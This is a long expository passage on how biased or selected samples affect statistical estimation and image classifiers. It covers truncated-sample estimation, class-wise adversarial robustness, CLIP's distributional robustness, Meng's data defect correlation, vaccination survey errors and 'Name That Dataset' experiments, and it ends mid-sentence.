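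A biased sample can reveal the part of a distribution it leaves out, because the shape of the visible part depends on the hidden part. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only values above 1 enter the data. If the mean is μ, values near 1 are e^((3−2μ)/2) times as common as values near 2. If the data show a ratio of 4.48, then μ is 0, and 84% of the distribution lies below 1, where there are no data.

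*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) gave an efficient algorithm for estimating a normal distribution in d dimensions from examples that fall in a visible set. The algorithm must be able to check whether any given point is in this set, and the set must have at least some fixed share of the probability. The algorithm reaches accuracy ε with about d²/ε² examples, the same order as without truncation.

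If the visible set (the values that can appear in the sample) is unknown, even infinitely many examples are provably not enough to recover the true distribution. When the visible set contains 10% of the probability, no method can guarantee an estimate within 0.45 of the true distribution in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (2019) shows that recovery is possible if the visible set belongs to a known family of limited complexity. Recovery therefore requires an assumption about either the selection or the set.

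Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, replace some of these assumptions with an imperfect reference sample. They study the case where a learner sees only positive examples, such as confirmed cases of a disease with no healthy people for comparison. A truncated sample has the same form if "positive" means "able to enter the data". Their main assumption is that, for every set S of inputs,

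$$p_{\text{target}}(S) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,p_{\text{ref}}(S)^{1/q}$$

for known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q of at least 1. If half the reference sample comes from the target and half is unrelated, this holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. The number of examples in their guarantee grows as 1/(εσ)^(2q), where ε is the allowed error, so such a half-contaminated reference multiplies it by four compared with a perfect one. The method also gives a test for whether certain kinds of data have been through truncation at all. But the inequality implies that anything absent from the reference distribution is absent from the target too, so the reference must still cover the whole target.

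*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) uses similar extrapolation to estimate a treatment's effects when some groups of people always or never receive it.

No known formula describes the whole distribution of photographs, so there is no equivalent of the normal curve to extend into a missing region. The trotting-horse calculation would also fail if the slow horses formed a separate group with its own average, and no one could detect such a group from the register of fast horses.

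### Partly known selection

People can sometimes simulate a selection process even if they can't write down the weights. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) builds the process into a simulator that draws possible parameter values from a prior distribution, generates a population for each, and removes the people whom the selection would exclude. A network trained on many such pairs of parameters and selected data then estimates the parameters from a real data set.

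The argument about A, B and C also applies to this method. If the prior treats the share of C as independent of the ratio of A to B, the data contain no information about that share, so a correct Bayesian estimate of it stays equal to the prior however much data the network receives.

Outside statistics can supply some of the information that a biased sample lacks. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) gives conditions under which researchers can recover the unbiased result by combining experiments on a biased subgroup with unbiased data about the whole population. Its algorithm finds which variables the outside data must include, and researchers must know the distribution of those variables precisely.

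Complete outside data are rarely available in medicine. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, consider a model trained on patients from one hospital and meant for the whole country. A census may show how income is distributed, but give only averages for other variables that affect who comes to the hospital. Instead of correcting the model's expected loss, they calculate an upper limit on it:

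$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[w(v)\cdot\frac{\max_u\,p(x,y \mid u,v)}{p(x,y \mid v)}\cdot L\right]$$

Here v is the selection variable that the census covers, such as income, and w(v) is its importance weight. The variable u also affects selection, but its full distribution in the target is unknown. The probabilities in the fraction come from the hospital's data. For each combination of inputs and outcome, the bound uses the value of u that makes that combination most common.

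Suppose that income plays no role, u is disability, and all of the model's errors occur on one combination of inputs and outcome. If that combination occurs in 5% of patients without a disability and 20% of patients with one, the bound is 20%. The actual error rate would be 6.5% if 10% of the target population had a disability and 9.5% if 30% did. When errors occur on several combinations, the value of u that makes each one most common can differ, so the bound can exceed the error rate of every group.

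Liu and colleagues also offer a way to find the unknown selection variables. They search for collection probabilities that make the weighted averages in the hospital's data match the published population averages, and keep the variables that clearly affect those probabilities. They report that the bound was close to the true loss in simulations and tests on medical records.

The bound assumes that selection depends only on u and v, and that every combination of variables in the target can also occur in the source. If the hospital treats only adults, the bound therefore can't limit a model's errors on children. Only the cruder limit is then available, which requires knowing the share of children in the target and counts the model as wrong on all of them.

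## What biased training data do to robustness

When collectors sample a region of the data manifold too rarely, the examples there lie far apart, which weakens any guarantee that depends on their spacing. The formulas for covering radius and robustness can roughly illustrate how much the guarantee weakens, although they describe a simplified learner rather than a real network.

### Thinly sampled regions

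If collectors sample one region of a k-dimensional manifold at r times the density of the rest, that region's covering radius is larger by a factor of about r^(−1/k), ignoring the logarithm. With r = 1/100, the factor is 10 on a two-dimensional manifold and 1.6 on a ten-dimensional one.

The ball-based learner of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell is guaranteed to withstand changes of up to g − h, where h is the covering radius and g is half the smallest distance between classes. The table applies this limit to a million random examples on a sphere of radius 1, with g = 1.

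| Relative sampling rate | h, k = 2 | Guaranteed change, k = 2 | h, k = 10 | Guaranteed change, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1/100 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0 | size of the gap | none | size of the gap | none |

The guarantee shrinks more in ten dimensions, even though the factor is smaller, because the covering radius is already large there. The learner has no guarantee in a region that collectors never sample, except perhaps at points near the edge that are close to examples outside it.

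Restoring coverage of an underrepresented region takes far fewer new examples if they all come from that region. If the region makes up 1% of the manifold, an even sample of a million has about 10,000 examples there, while a sample of the same size with r = 1/100 has about 100. Adding 9,900 examples from the region restores its covering radius. Collecting in the old proportions would take about 99 million more examples to do the same.

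Some general evidence links sample density to robustness. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a review of 57 papers on how data affect adversarial robustness, reports that classes with denser samples tend to have higher robust accuracy and that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions. But a class can be sparse because its images vary a lot, which makes it harder to learn for reasons other than low density.

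### Weak classes in balanced data

Classes differ in robustness even when each has the same number of training images. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the full CIFAR-10 set, which has 5,000 training images per class. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
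|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training reduced standard accuracy the most, and improved robust accuracy the least, in the classes that were already hardest. Xu and colleagues explain this using two normally distributed classes, one wider than the other. For example, suppose the narrow class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the wide class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. The best boundary moves from −0.34 for unaltered inputs to 0.24 under attack, which is closer to the wide class.

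| Boundary | Standard error, narrow | Standard error, wide | Robust error, narrow | Robust error, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 11% | 35% |

The new boundary lowers the average robust error from 25% to 23%, but the wide class does worse on both measures. Each boundary is already the best possible for the true distribution, so more data would not close the gap.

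Under ordinary training, Xu and colleagues' network erred six times as often on cats as on cars, though they regard the differences between classes as negligible. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also found differences between classes in ordinary networks, and that adversarial training tends to widen them.

The same classes have stayed weak in later networks. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 models using a guaranteed lower limit on how much an attacker must change an image to fool the model, averaged over each class. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four. The models were trained in many different ways, so the weakness probably comes from the images themselves, for example because cats and dogs look alike.

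Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which is true of absolute gaps but not of relative ones. Automobiles scored about twice as high as cats in the model with the highest average score, while the best class scored seven times as high as cats in a model with less than a quarter of that average. Cats therefore scored better in the most robust models, both in absolute terms and relative to other classes.

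### Long-tailed training sets

A *long-tailed* data set has a few common classes and many rare ones. Researchers make long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 by keeping fewer images from each successive class. With an imbalance ratio of 50, the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 100. The test set remains balanced, so all classes are equally likely in the target distribution, and the biasing function is 50 times as high for the most common class as for the rarest.

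In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a network at several ratios and tested it with AutoAttack. The way the sets are made determines the second column of the table.

| Imbalance ratio | Training images, about | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,400 | 79.5% | 35.5% |
| 20 | 17,000 | 74.1% | 32.0% |
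| 50 | 14,000 | 62.3% | 28.2% |
| 100 | 12,400 | 56.7% | 26.0% |

A higher ratio also leaves fewer images, so these figures mix the effects of bias and scarcity. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues trained another network on a balanced set of the same size as a long-tailed one. Scarcity alone lowered the accuracy of every class. With the long-tailed set, accuracy fell steeply from common to rare classes, but the most common classes were more robust than in the networks trained on balanced data.

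The covering radius doesn't explain that last result. Bias moves the boundaries between classes as well as thinning out the examples. A network trained mostly on airplanes tends to predict "airplane", so an attacker finds it harder to make the network misclassify an airplane, but easier to make it label an image from a rare class as "airplane".

Robustness can differ greatly between common and rare classes. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) tested standard adversarial training with an imbalance ratio of 50 and a 20-step attack. Robust accuracy was 26.3% overall but only 13.2% on the eight rarest classes, which implies about 79% on the two most common.

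Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, derive how far the training objective departs from the goal of equal robustness. With C classes, where class i has share P(y_i) of the training data and robust error R_i, and class 1 is the most common, the average over equal classes exceeds the average over the training data by

$$\sum_{i=2}^{C}\left(\frac{1}{C}-P(y_i)\right)(R_i-R_1)$$

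Suppose two classes make up 98% and 2% of the data and have robust errors of 20% and 90%. The training objective weights the classes by frequency, giving an average error of 21.4%, while weighting them equally gives 55%. The difference is (0.5 − 0.02) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.336, or 33.6 percentage points. Halving the rare class's error would lower the training objective by less than one point, so training puts little pressure on that error.

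Zhang and colleagues propose training with stronger attacks on rare classes and weaker ones on common classes. In the covering argument, this means putting larger balls around examples that lie further apart. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, this method raised robust accuracy on the eight rarest classes from 13.2% to 18.6%.

The method of Zhao and colleagues raised it further, to 27.9%, and overall robust accuracy rose to 35.3%. Their method starts from the same class-specific attacks and adds three corrections:

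- It adjusts the network's scores during training for the frequency of each class.
- It periodically attacks some of the training images and gives more weight to the classes that do badly.
- It adds a penalty for the particular confusions that occur most, especially of rare classes with common ones.

The frequency adjustment contributed most. In a version built on another form of adversarial training, removing it lowered robust accuracy on the rare classes from 27.1% to 20.5%, while removing any other single component lowered it to about 25%. Part of the gain on rare classes came from trading away accuracy on common ones. The overall figures imply that robust accuracy on the two most common classes fell from about 79% to 65%.

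*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) reports consistent gains for rare classes from penalizing altered training examples that stray from the manifold of their class, as measured in the network's internal features.

### Backgrounds and households

A biased sample can also harm a classifier even without an attack. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a *spurious correlation* as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. A well-known test by Sagawa and colleagues shows most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land.

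Suppose that 95% of waterbirds are pictured on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A classifier that looks only at the background is then 95% accurate on a test set from the same source. It gets every waterbird on land wrong, and its accuracy falls to 50% where the two backgrounds are equally common for both kinds of bird. These errors barely lower the average accuracy on the original test set because the unusual combinations are rare there. Shah and colleagues summarize Sagawa and colleagues as showing that standard training can fail on minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues proposed minimizing the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss.

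That remedy requires knowing which group each training image belongs to. Just Train Twice, a method described by Liu and colleagues, doesn't need this information. It trains a simple model, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the bird example, those would mostly be birds on unusual backgrounds. Like other forms of reweighting, the method needs at least some examples of the rare combinations.

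De Vries and colleagues studied a geographical version of the problem by testing object-recognition systems on photographs of household objects from homes in many countries and at many income levels. The systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer households. Missing training images are a plausible cause, since a stove or a toothbrush can look quite different from one home to another. But the study tested systems that were already trained, so it can't separate this cause from others, such as darker rooms.

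### What made CLIP robust

Experiments that change the training data provide stronger evidence. The best-known ones concern CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of its test set, while CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP loses less.

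*Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy that ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet score typically reach on it. If models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the shifted set, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points. Subtracting the typical accuracy removes the advantage that a more accurate model has on almost any test.

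CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its data, its use of text and its *contrastive* objective, which trains the network to match each image to its own caption. To test the effect of the text and the objective separately from the data, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP models.

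They then did the reverse with 14.8 million Flickr images, a collection on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images without text, then trained it to classify the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on the Flickr images | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
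| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Effective robustness was again similar, so it depended on the training images and hardly changed when only the training objective did. The wording of the test-time text prompts made no real difference either. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.

These experiments don't show which property of the web images matters. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained about 28 CLIP models on subsets of a large web collection in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. According to *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025), removing drawings, paintings and other non-natural images reduced CLIP's generalization to about that of ImageNet-trained models. Therefore, much of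 CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles depended on having seen other styles in training.

Kempf and colleagues tested this by controlling the mixture of styles in the training data. They trained CLIP models on natural images plus various additions, then evaluated them on sketches of a fixed set of classes. Every model's training data included natural images of those classes.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
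|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes in the answer list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside the answer list | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes in the answer list | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside the answer list | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches including the test classes | 44.3% |

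Training on other styles helped a lot, so data from neighbouring regions of the distribution can partly make up for a gap in the training data. But even with the best mixture without sketches of the test classes, the model scored 7 points lower than the one trained with them.

Including images in a given style, such as sketches, for only some classes was sometimes worse than including none. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model shown sketches of only some classes learns that every sketch belongs to one of them, a spurious correlation created by how the data were collected. With quick line drawings, accuracy was 50.7% on classes whose drawings were in the training set and 1.7% on the rest.

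### Architecture, scale and training objective

Some of these results depend on more than the data. CLIP models consistently did better than classifiers trained with class labels on comparable mixtures of styles. Kempf and colleagues think the richness of the captions may explain this. Fang and colleagues had found almost no benefit from captions when the images were the same. But they used captions recovered for ImageNet photographs, which vary little in style, and their CLIP model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. They could have missed a benefit that appears only with more varied data or more accurate models.

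Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on random subsets of a data set changed accuracy but not effective robustness. This is good evidence that more images from the same distribution don't explain CLIP's advantage. But effective robustness excludes, by design, any gain that comes with higher ordinary accuracy. A larger training set can still reduce errors on shifted images, which is what users care about.

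There is less evidence on architecture. Fang and colleagues rely on OpenAI's finding that the design and size of its CLIP models didn't affect their robustness. Kempf and colleagues found that the data had consistent effects with two other network designs, so those effects aren't peculiar to one architecture. Neither study varied data, architecture, scale and objective together over comparable ranges. The data also had more opportunity to affect robustness, because ImageNet and a web collection are very different, while the networks tested have fairly similar designs.

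The CLIP findings also don't extend to adversarial examples, which Fang and colleagues deliberately left out. The training objective is decisive for robustness to those examples. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, models trained in the ordinary way on balanced data had a robust error of 100% in every class.

In adversarial training, both the data and the objective affect robustness. On the long-tailed set of Zhao and colleagues, a wider network left robust accuracy on the eight rarest classes at 13.1%, while the new objective more than doubled it. The new objective also raised overall robust accuracy from 26.3% to 35.3%, but Xu and colleagues reached 43.6% by training a similar network in the standard way on the full balanced set. The full set also has 3.6 times as many images, so that difference can't be attributed to balance alone.

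## Measuring the gap when the data are biased

Most of the studies described so far could measure the effects of bias because the researchers had something better to compare with, such as a balanced test set they had made themselves. People who work with real data often have nothing to compare them with, and the usual checks can't show whether the data are biased.

A held-out test set, split off at random, follows the source distribution, like the training set. In the earlier example, dark, medium and bright scenes make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the target but 10%, 40% and 50% of the source. If a model misclassifies 20% of dark scenes, 5% of medium ones and 2% of bright ones, its error is 8.6% on the target and 5% on the source. The error measured on a held-out test set would therefore be about 5%, even with a million photographs.

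In a control experiment for *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) drew three sets of images at random from one collection and trained a network to tell which set an image came from. With few enough images, the network memorized them all and scored 100% in training, but it scored about 33% on new images, no better than guessing. A training set and its held-out test set are also random samples from one collection, so comparing them can't expose a bias they share.

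Coverage estimates computed inside the data set, such as the Good–Turing estimate, have the same fault, because they too describe only the source.

### The regress of reference samples

Measuring bias takes a second sample, and the result depends on how well that sample represents the true distribution. Suppose a data set A lies at a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 from a reference set B. If B is within 0.1 of the true distribution, the triangle inequality puts A between 0.3 and 0.5 from it. If nobody knows how far B is from the true distribution, A might be closer to it than B is. Comparing B with a third sample doesn't resolve this unless we know how close the third sample is to the true distribution.

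One of the two ways to stop the regress is to assume that some sample is representative. Choi and colleagues, who corrected a biased set of faces with a small reference set, concede that an unbiased data set may not exist. They rely on the collection practices of organizations such as the World Bank, which take care to collect representative data but can't do so at a very large scale.

The other way is to make the sample representative by design. If researchers draw at random from a complete list of the population, the procedure itself limits the likely error, and they don't need another sample to confirm it. Even a small random sample is informative. If 300 random draws include no dusk scenes, dusk scenes probably make up less than 1% of the population, because if their share were 1%, the chance of drawing none would be only about 5%.

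There is no list of all photographs to sample from, and it is not clear what the population is. Random sampling works better for narrower populations. For example, a hospital can pick scans at random from those it takes next month and have specialists label them, although next year's patients may differ.

Researchers can also avoid the regress by creating the bias themselves, as in the experiments that removed some of the images from CIFAR-10 classes, or by constructing images with known geometry, as Koulakis and Seibold did. These tests can show whether a method measures or corrects a known fault, but not how large that fault is in a dataset collected from the web.

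### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average taken from a biased sample. Let G be any number attached to each member of a population of size N, for example 1 if a classifier errs on a photograph and 0 if it doesn't. If the data include n members, and f = n/N is the fraction included, then

$$\bar G_{\text{sample}} - \bar G_{\text{population}} \;=\; \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

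Here σ is the standard deviation of G, and ρ is the correlation between G and being included in the data, both taken over the whole population. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*.

To prove the formula, let R be 1 for members in the data and 0 for the rest, so that the population average of R is f. The sample average of G is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

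Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of a million photographs, but on only 8% of the 10,000 in its test set. Then σ is 0.3, √((N − n)/n) is 9.95, and ρ is −0.02/(9.95 × 0.3) ≈ −0.0067. This tiny correlation means that the test set includes 0.8% of the photographs the classifier gets wrong and 1.02% of those it gets right. If collectors draw at random, the magnitude of ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.001 for a population of a million.

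Correlations that small matter a lot in large populations. Take 1% of a population of 230 million, roughly the number of eligible voters in the United States, with a correlation of 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √99 × σ ≈ 0.05σ. A random sample of m people has a typical error of about σ/√m, so the 2.3 million responses are worth as much as

$$m = \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\frac{1}{0.005^2} \approx 404$$

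random draws. For a vote share near 50%, the error is about 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula for random samples would give a margin of 0.07 points, so anyone who trusted it would be very confident of a wrong figure.

Meng took the 0.005 from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their vote. The actual result tended to fall further outside the survey's margin of error in states with larger electorates.

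The table extends the calculation to other fractions of the same population.

| Fraction included | People included | Worth in random draws, ρ = 0.005 | Worth in random draws, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 404 | 4 |
| 10% | 23 million | 4,444 | 44 |
| 50% | 115 million | 40,000 | 400 |
| 80% | 184 million | 160,000 | 1,600 |

The fraction of the population sampled matters, not the number of examples. With a correlation of 0.005, a billion images from a population of a trillion would estimate an average only about as accurately as 40 random ones.

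The rows describe different data sets, not one collection as it grows. If collectors gather ten times as much data at the same relative rates, the bias stays the same and ρ rises by a factor of about √10. Two per cent of the voters, reached in the same way as the first one per cent, would still be worth about 404 draws. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of passively collected data, discusses Meng and notes that it reaches a similar conclusion, that adding data is an inefficient way to make up for faults in sampling.

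The identity is pure algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose, except that the recorded values are correct. But it can't measure bias by itself. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out, the sample contains only members with R = 1, so it can't provide an estimate of ρ. Calculating ρ requires the population average, and anyone who has that already knows the error. Without the population average, the identity can still be used to calculate how large a correlation would be enough to overturn a conclusion.

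The correlation also depends as much on the quantity being averaged as on the data. The same photographs can have a correlation near zero for the share of indoor scenes and a large one for a classifier's error. Meng therefore insists that data quality is always relative to a particular study.

### Vaccination surveys

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the Covid-19 vaccine doses given in the United States, which provided a population average for surveys about vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the counts with three online surveys of adults.

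| Survey | Average responses | Recruitment | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Addresses with a known phone number or e-mail | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% margins contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A random sample of 10 typically gives an error of 16 points, since 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16. With about 250 million adults in the country, an error of 17 points corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01.

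Part of the bias came from education. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey under-represented them by nearly 20 percentage points and did not correct for it. But the Household Pulse survey weighted its responses by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points off. Its respondents must have differed from other people in ways that the weights didn't capture.

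The Axios-Ipsos panel came closer to a random sample of the whole population, which would not need another sample to check it for bias. Its organizers drew addresses at random from the postal service's list and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Household Pulse survey also drew addresses at random, but only from the 81% for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or e-mail.

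The benchmark also has errors, because some offices report doses late. Bradley and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming the CDC counts were off by 5% or 10%. When somewhat more than half of adults have had a dose, a 10% error in the count is five or six percentage points. That could account for all of the smallest survey's error, but not all of the error in either of the other two. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that these scenarios might miss deeper problems in the reporting.

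*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that the data defect correlation doesn't separate sampling bias from other survey errors, can rise without any change in how people enter the sample, and doesn't show whether a survey is good enough for following trends. This is a fair criticism of the measure, since a constant bias would cancel out of any comparison over time, but the bias in these surveys grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May. The ranking of states improved over the same months. In the Facebook survey, its rank correlation with the CDC's ranking rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

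The pattern was similar in India. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with about 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, while one with about 2,700 responses overestimated it by 14%.

### Telling two data sets apart

When researchers have no population average to compare with, they can at least test whether two samples come from the same distribution. As in density-ratio estimation, they train a classifier to predict which data set each example came from, then test it on held-out examples.

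If the two sets are equally large, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + TV}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the brightness example, the best rule is to answer "target" for dark scenes and "source" for bright ones. It is right 60% of the time, and the total variation is 0.2. Any real classifier does at most as well as the best one, so an accuracy of 80% on a large held-out set shows that the total variation is at least 0.6.

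The test can show that two distributions differ but not that they are the same, because a score at chance level may only mean that the classifier is too weak. Two data sets can also be hard to tell apart because they share a bias. A high score doesn't show which data set is nearer to the target, or whether the difference affects any task that people care about.

Torralba and Efros made the test famous in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on simple descriptions of images from 12 collections, and it identified the right collection far more often than chance. Yet their creators had mostly tried to sample the visual world as broadly as they could. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) summarizes Torralba and Efros's conclusions that the collections had a strong built-in bias, that most of it came from their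 different goals, and that some remained even when the comparison used only cut-out objects of one kind. A classifier that learned to recognize cars in one collection tended to do badly on the cars in another.

Liu and He repeated the game with much larger collections. Their main test used YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web). They trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each, and it classified 84.7% of the test images correctly. Twenty researchers, who could look through the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

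Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 ways to choose three of the six collections. It was lowest, at 62.8%, for CC, DataComp and LAION, probably because DataComp and LAION look alike. Both come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered them in similar ways.

Liu and He also measured how well features learned from one collection suit another. On each collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss. This is more useful evidence than the game because it shows that the differences between collections affect what a network learns, and not only whether it can name the collection.

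### What gives the data sets away

A network could tell which collection an image came from by its content, because one collection may have more landscapes and fewer logos than another, or by traces of how the collection's makers processed the files. Only the first is a bias in what the collection shows. Liu and He tried to rule out the second by blurring the images, adding noise, changing their colours or shrinking them. Accuracy stayed at 75% or more in most of these tests and fell to 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. But their finding that a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, far above the human score, raises doubts about how much more.

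Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed most of the information from the images and trained a new classifier on what was left. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth of each pixel | 73.1% |
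| Map of object and surface types | 69.8% |
| Written description, one paragraph | 66.1% |
| Written description, one sentence | 63.8% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The written descriptions of the images are the best evidence that the datasets differ in content, because text carries no traces of compression or resizing. Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has more digital graphics.

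Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace most of the accuracy to image size instead. The collections store images at different typical sizes. Researchers shrink or enlarge them all to 224 × 224 pixels before training, and this leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested the explanation in three ways:

- They gave trained classifiers meaningless computer-made textures. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the three networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a common size in CC, they assigned about half to CC.
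- They shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, which hides some of the patterns. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.
- They shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size again and kept only the difference from the original. Classifiers trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, higher than on the images themselves.

The last test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference between an image and its resized copy also contains the edges and surface detail of whatever the image shows. The textures are better evidence because they have no content.

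To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou stopped training on the collections' names. They described each image with DINOv2, a network that had learned general visual features without labels, and sorted the descriptions into three clusters. Even the best matching of clusters to collections was right for only 47% of images. The same procedure recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 82% accuracy, so it can find groups when they are distinct.

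Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier scores suggest. The resizing experiments support this, but 47% probably understates the difference. Clustering finds the largest divisions among the pooled images, such as people against landscapes, and these need not be the divisions between collections. Another of their tests was to separate original images from artificially sharpened copies. Clustering scored 50%, which is chance, while a simple classifier on the same DINOv2 features scored 77%. They count this in favour of clustering, because sharpening doesn't change the content, but it also shows that clustering can miss a difference that is present in the features. The scores of 64% to 66% from written descriptions are a more convincing estimate of how well content alone distinguishes these three collections.

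Processing traces can also be harmful. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports a weak correlation in ImageNet between an image's compression settings and its class (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). In a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, the correlation is 0.067. Networks trained on this version encoded the settings more clearly, and the settings influenced their predictions more. If photographs of one class mostly come from one website, a network can learn to associate that website's compression with the class.

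### Replicating a test set

Another way to get a second sample is to repeat the original collection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took Flickr images uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to confirm the labels. This produced ImageNetV2, the test set on which CLIP lost less accuracy than other models.

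Every model did worse on the new images. The drop was 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

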